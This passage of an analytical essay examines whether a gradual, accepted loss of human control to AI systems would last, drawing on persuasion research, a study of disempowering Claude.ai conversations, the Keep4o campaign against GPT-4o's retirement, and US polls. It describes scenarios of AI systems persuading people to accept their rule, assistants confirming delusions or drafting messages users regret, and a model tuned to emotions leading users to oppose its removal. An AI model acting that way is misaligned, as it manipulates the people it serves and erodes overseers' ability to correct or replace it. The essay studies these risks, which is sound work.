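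A critic replied that most of the world's ideas have never depended on Xhosa people to spread, yet those ideas have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Ideas that don't need people to spread could become indifferent to human interests, but the argument so far doesn't show why they would become hostile. Kulveit thinks the most likely danger is ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them, which is milder than mass death. He expects disempowerment to feel fine to the people it happens to, because their culture will include explanations of why it is good.

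That possibility affects how long a loss of control would last. Hunger discredited the prophecy within about a year, but a belief that made people lose influence without going hungry would never be tested in that way.

One reader of Davidson's notes compared this kind of persuasion to French aristocrats reading Voltaire and other critics of their class before the Revolution. They read these critics because they were the wittiest writers available, and some aristocrats were sincerely persuaded to give up privileges. AI systems might likewise become the most engaging writers and make the case for their own rule. The comparison is only partly convincing, because fear also played a part. When nobles in the National Assembly renounced their feudal rights on the night of 4 August 1789, peasants had been burning country houses for weeks.

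The same reader also noted that wit was scarce in the eighteenth century, and the court could not find a Voltaire who flattered it. With advanced AI, by contrast, he argued that groups that wanted people to stay in charge might need only 1% of the money spent on content to produce work nearly as engaging as everyone else's. That would help if people chose what to read on its merits, but if they read whatever a feed showed them, they might see one such article in a hundred.

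### People who fight back

These accounts contain very little conflict. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that this makes them implausible. According to the paper, they allow for feedback that worsens each problem but not feedback that slows it, and they treat people as onlookers. The paper argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, organise, and change the course of events, perhaps long before AI became as capable as they feared.

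He expects two rival blocs. One would consist of the AI industry's owners, its sympathisers and people who depend on it for a living. The other would be people who had lost jobs, status or independence. He points to the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Recent examples include hunger strikes outside AI companies and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which won rules on the use of AI.

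Earlier resistance to machines had mixed results. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and hanged some of them, and mechanisation went on. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the Swing riots of 1830, so even poor and badly organised people sometimes slowed a technology down.

Jedlička also draws on reactance, the response to threatened freedoms that Scott cited. An AI system that watched people closely and told them what to do might make them want to regain the freedom they had lost. Other people might instead grow attached to such systems. In one experiment he cites, young children who had robots at home turned to them for comfort within days when their mothers were away.

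Reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to something one values, makes it harder for AI systems to gain control openly. It also gives some support to the thesis that a loss of control lasts longer when people accept it or fail to notice it. People under coercion see such a threat every day, while people who chose each step themselves, or never noticed the steps, see nothing to resist.

The rival blocs are a bigger problem for the thesis because they cast doubt on whether most people would accept AI control. If 40% of a country defended the AI systems and 40% hated them, AI control would depend on both approval and force, as many past regimes did. The defenders might also come out onto the streets, a possibility that Granovetter's model of crowds leaves out.

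Christiano had partly anticipated this criticism. He expected popular movements for reform but thought they would be badly aimed because people would not understand what had gone wrong. He also expected some countries to slow AI down and to fall behind economically and militarily as a result.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagined voters electing one politician after another who promises to keep humans in charge, and finding that none of them has a policy that works. In this scenario, 30% or 40% of people might have no job and plenty of time to protest, and governments would restrict protest because they could not survive it. Governments have long left people free partly because workers need to move around and manage their own affairs, and that reason would no longer apply.

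These replies help explain how AI control could last despite opposition, but they give much less support to the claim that it would last because people accepted it. Voters who keep choosing human control and never get it are resigned at best, and once the police break up their marches, they are being coerced.

Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning. He does not say what would decide between these outcomes, so his argument gives reason to think a quiet loss of control is less likely, but does not show how long one would last.

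### What human rulers have lacked

AI systems could do some things that no human ruler has been able to do, and not all of these would make accepted control last longer than coerced control.

AI systems could tailor persuasion to each person. The Chinese textbooks had a median persuasion rate of 8%. If an AI system tried fifteen different arguments, and each won over 8% of those who still disagreed, it would persuade about 71% of those who disagreed at the start. Real people would be harder to persuade after the first few attempts, since the easily persuaded would already have changed their minds. But a system that knew people well might not need a majority, since one well-chosen convert was enough to stop the protest among the ten frightened people almost at once. A system that talks to everybody might be able to identify that person, which a textbook cannot do. It could also renew acceptance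 in each generation, which could make its control last longer.

AI systems could also provide for people steadily, at least for a time. Duvenaud expects a long period in which people live in luxury while the AI economy grows around them, followed by competition for something scarce, such as land or power. He admits this is one of the vaguer parts of his argument, because keeping people alive might continue to take very few resources. If he is right, people's living conditions would show little sign of the coming competition. Suppose the AI economy uses 1% of a country's land and doubles its use every five years. It would use 32% after 25 years and 64% after 30, and a little over three years later it would need all of it. People might accept the arrangement for almost the whole period in which they could still have changed it.

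Finally, AI systems would not need people's labour. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Losing that protection helps to explain how people could lose control. It would also make every kind of loss harder to reverse, but it would probably prolong rule by force the most, since such rule has often ended when soldiers or workers stopped cooperating. If AI police and AI workers cut the yearly chance of reversing coerced disempowerment from the 5% in the earlier illustration to the 0.5% assumed for endorsed disempowerment, both kinds would last equally long on average.

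## What AI users and the public now show

People's behaviour so far fits both the forecasts of quiet acceptance and those of resistance. Users hand personal decisions to chatbots and rate the results highly, and some organised to save a chatbot its maker wanted to retire. Yet most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and should stay under human control. AI systems do not yet govern any of these people, so this evidence shows only their inclinations while they could still change course.

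### Disempowerment in a single conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of whether AI assistants weaken people's control over their own lives. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude on the consumer site Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

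They studied situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that the land is only scrub. It might get the facts right but pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife, when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might run short of time and submit a comment that the assistant wrote and that misstates her view.

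The durability thesis is about a larger loss, that of a whole group's influence. Someone could understand her situation perfectly and act on her own values in a country where AI systems ran every ministry. Sharma and colleagues accept that the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could happen with or without situational disempowerment. They also don't treat deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself, so a sailor who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to steer by the stars does not count as disempowered. Their study is therefore about habits that might make a loss of control easier, and it cannot show that society has lost control of anything.

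Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers mainly assessed each conversation's potential to disempower the user. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls prescriptions and knows more than he does, but whether she disempowers him depends on how she uses that power. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

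| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |

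Even the most common severe problem appeared in only about one conversation in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both of these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

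At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Because such conversations are so rare, even a low error rate could change the estimate a lot. The rate corresponds to 1,140 conversations in the sample of 1.5 million, and if Opus had wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of them would be mistakes. Opus agreed with human raters to within one level of severity more than 95% of the time, but it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The results may also not apply to other assistants, which behave differently and attract different users.

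### Approval now and regret later

The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users rose from late 2024 to late 2025, most sharply from around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. This trend comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards more personal conversations cannot fully explain the increase.

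The rise may still come partly from a change in who gives ratings. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowering potential and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the share with disempowering potential rises from 5% to about 7%. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. New Claude models came out around the time the rise began, but the rates climbed over several months. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the change to any one cause.

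Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds. This is the study's most direct support for the idea that people will endorse their own disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pattern could reflect a weakness of short-term ratings or "a robust human desire to defer". They could not know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

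When the transcript showed that harm had already occurred, users who had taken on a false belief still rated their conversations above average, while those who had acted against their own values rated theirs well below average. In one group of about fifty cases, people had come to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance. Most kept these beliefs, although some had ended relationships or lost money because of them. In another group of about fifty cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

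The low ratings in the second group partly result from the method, since the researchers found these cases by looking for signs such as regret. But the contrast also fits the difference between an unnoticed loss and one that people have noticed. Someone who sends a clumsy message to a former partner may get an angry reply within the hour. If a parliament followed an AI system's poor advice about pensions, the result might not be visible for thirty years, and voters could keep approving of the advice until then.

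Users' approval could also make disempowering replies more common, because companies train assistants partly on what users like. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers roughly as human raters would. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, collected 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common. In this test, training on human preferences would have neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

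### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users have also organised to defend an AI system. OpenAI's GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Thousands protested within hours under the slogan Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

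Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% came from people who depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but that is only 16 of 31 posts. Grief and attachment were not clearly more common in posts about lost choice. The pattern resembles reactance, since people spoke of their rights more often when they felt the change had been forced on them.

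OpenAI withdrew the model for good more gradually. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Protest peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

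Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% cited users' rights and 28% said nothing else could replace it. Users mostly argued about whether OpenAI should replace the model at all. Only 2% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

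The protesters knew what they had lost, wanted it back and acted together, so they met every condition for a constituency for reversal except that they had lost an AI system. A government that tried to take back decisions from AI systems people had grown fond of might face similar protests, as Jedlička's forecast of rival blocs implies. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considered this a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This could happen even if the AI system had not planned it and did not want to survive.

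But these users wanted human control over a powerful institution. They were asking for a say in what a company did with a service that many of them paid for, not for GPT-4o to rule anybody. Their defeat in February also shows how little control they had. They could choose the model only while its maker allowed it, so they had not delegated anything in the full sense.

The movement was also tiny. Wu counted 6,270 accounts over eight months, or about eight for every million of the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025. Most people who missed GPT-4o probably never posted about it, and most users may not have minded the change. Still, the movement won a reversal in August, when the loss was sudden and the company worried about its customers.

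### How far a conversation can change minds

If people do not already approve of AI control, AI systems might persuade them to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which was first published in June and later extended. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

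The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did. To find people who could match that, the researchers picked the best of 1,154 ordinary people through a tournament, hired professional canvassers, and recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

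| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | The AI systems' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters still lost to the AI that had beaten them, even though they had practised against it and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They matched its persuasiveness only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims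 were false. A population would therefore have trouble telling whether an AI system had won its approval honestly.

In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

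Most of this effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Acceptance that came from one conversation would not sustain a loss of control for decades, whereas years of lessons from a state textbook had an effect that researchers could still detect after students had left school.

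Many people, however, talk to an AI system every day. If each conversation produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the effects added up, seven conversations would produce a lasting shift of about 13 points. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up, and people might grow tired of the arguments or start to distrust them. The AI systems in these experiments also argued for the positions researchers assigned them, and campaigners could instruct them to argue for human control. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that power could go to whoever has the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions those systems will argue for.

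### What Americans tell pollsters

The strongest evidence against widespread acceptance comes from opinion polls. Fox News conducted three polls, each of about 1,000 registered voters, and reported the results in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The newest figures come from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The table paraphrases the questions.

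| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Should the US develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Carefully, about 80%; rapidly, about 20% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Is the use of AI in the US moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly? | Too fast, about 60%; right pace, about 30%; too slowly, 6% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | The public, 80%; innovation, 19% |
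| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | Too fast, 64%; about right, 27%; too slow, 8% |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | How important is it for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | "Extremely" or "very" important, about 80% |

Most Democrats and most Republicans want AI to stay under human control, which is unusual agreement for a political question in the United States. But people can easily call a goal important when nobody mentions what they would have to give up for it. About as many people rated protecting workers as highly important, and most also wanted to limit environmental harm and help the economy grow.

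People's wishes also conflict. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) reported on a survey of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it altogether. Yet most also thought that the US must develop AI faster than China. A government could hardly satisfy both wishes without an agreement with China, and the voters in the May poll split 51% to 49% over whether to coordinate with other countries at all. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of competitive pressure could defeat people who dislike where AI is heading.

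These poll questions are about how fast companies develop AI and what the government should do about it. The answers do not show whether people would let an AI system set interest rates or divide up a hospital budget if it did the job well. Someone could want AI to stay under human control and still be happy with an AI-run hospital, as long as a minister could overrule the system. That would be delegation, and it could later turn into a loss of control even if that person's poll answers stayed the same.

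### A majority without an organisation

About 80% of voters in the December poll wanted caution on AI, but they disagreed about who should oversee it: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In January, 63% had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. By October, few Americans thought either main party would handle the issue better than the other, so a worried voter had no obvious way to vote on it.

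Some of this worry sounds like resignation. A Minnesota truck driver who expected self-driving trucks to take his job told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If most of the 64% who think AI is developing too fast feel as he does, their opposition might not slow its development. But that opposition might also spread quickly if they saw that change was possible.

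Opposition has begun to take other forms. By October 2026, the data centres that run AI had become a prominent issue in major midterm races, and the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In the October poll, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI.

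Employees of AI companies have more direct influence than voters, because the companies need their work. In July 2026 some of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the pace of AI development. According to Wu, signatories had to use a company email address or other evidence to prove where they worked. This made the list more credible and let employees see that real colleagues shared their concern. Kuran's work on hidden opinions suggests that knowing this can lead more people to express their views openly. The employees' influence would shrink if AI systems took over more of the research.

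One signatory, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, had also taken a side in the dispute over GPT-4o, calling the model "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and writing that he hoped it would die soon. People who agree that humans should be in charge may disagree bitterly about which humans. Roon could claim to be defending human control against a model he thought unsafe, while the Keep4o campaigners could claim to be defending it against a company that ignored its users.

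### Reliance and opposition in the same people

Many people who use AI regularly also want it developed carefully. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 48% of voters used AI at least once a month and about 80% favoured careful development. Even if every voter who did not favour caution was a monthly user, at least 28% of all voters must have been in both groups, which is nearly three in five of the monthly users. Growing use has not so far made the public less worried. Use had risen by 6 points in six months, and the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, to 63%.

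The thumbs-up ratings on Claude.ai and the poll answers do not contradict each other. A person may drive to work every day and vote for a lower speed limit. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for advice benefits at once, whether or not anyone else does the same, while her vote on AI policy affects everybody and requires almost nothing of her. The ratings therefore measure what people enjoy in the moment, while the polls measure what they think should happen to society.

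For the durability thesis, the polls are a better guide to what people want now than the conversations or the Keep4o campaign. If AI systems took control of American society in the next few years, most people would probably see the change as forced on them or as something they could not prevent. It would start as coerced disempowerment or resigned acceptance, and many people would want control back. The conversations and the Keep4o campaign suggest how that number might fall as people came to trust the systems' judgement, grew attached to them and had more to lose by giving them up.

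That process may have hardly begun. In January 2026, 53% of voters said AI had not made much difference to their lives, so most people could still oppose it without expecting to lose much. Among voters under 30, 45% said AI had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them, compared with 26% and 20% of all voters. If benefits lead to acceptance, young people should be the first to show it, but the poll results are mixed. In May, 69% of them called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of voters aged 65 and over, and 66% put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of the older group. But in October, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people aged 60 and over.

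Even today's young adults grew up before AI systems could do much for them, so they can still compare life with and without these systems. A child born when ChatGPT was released, in November 2022, will not be old enough to vote in the United States until 2040.
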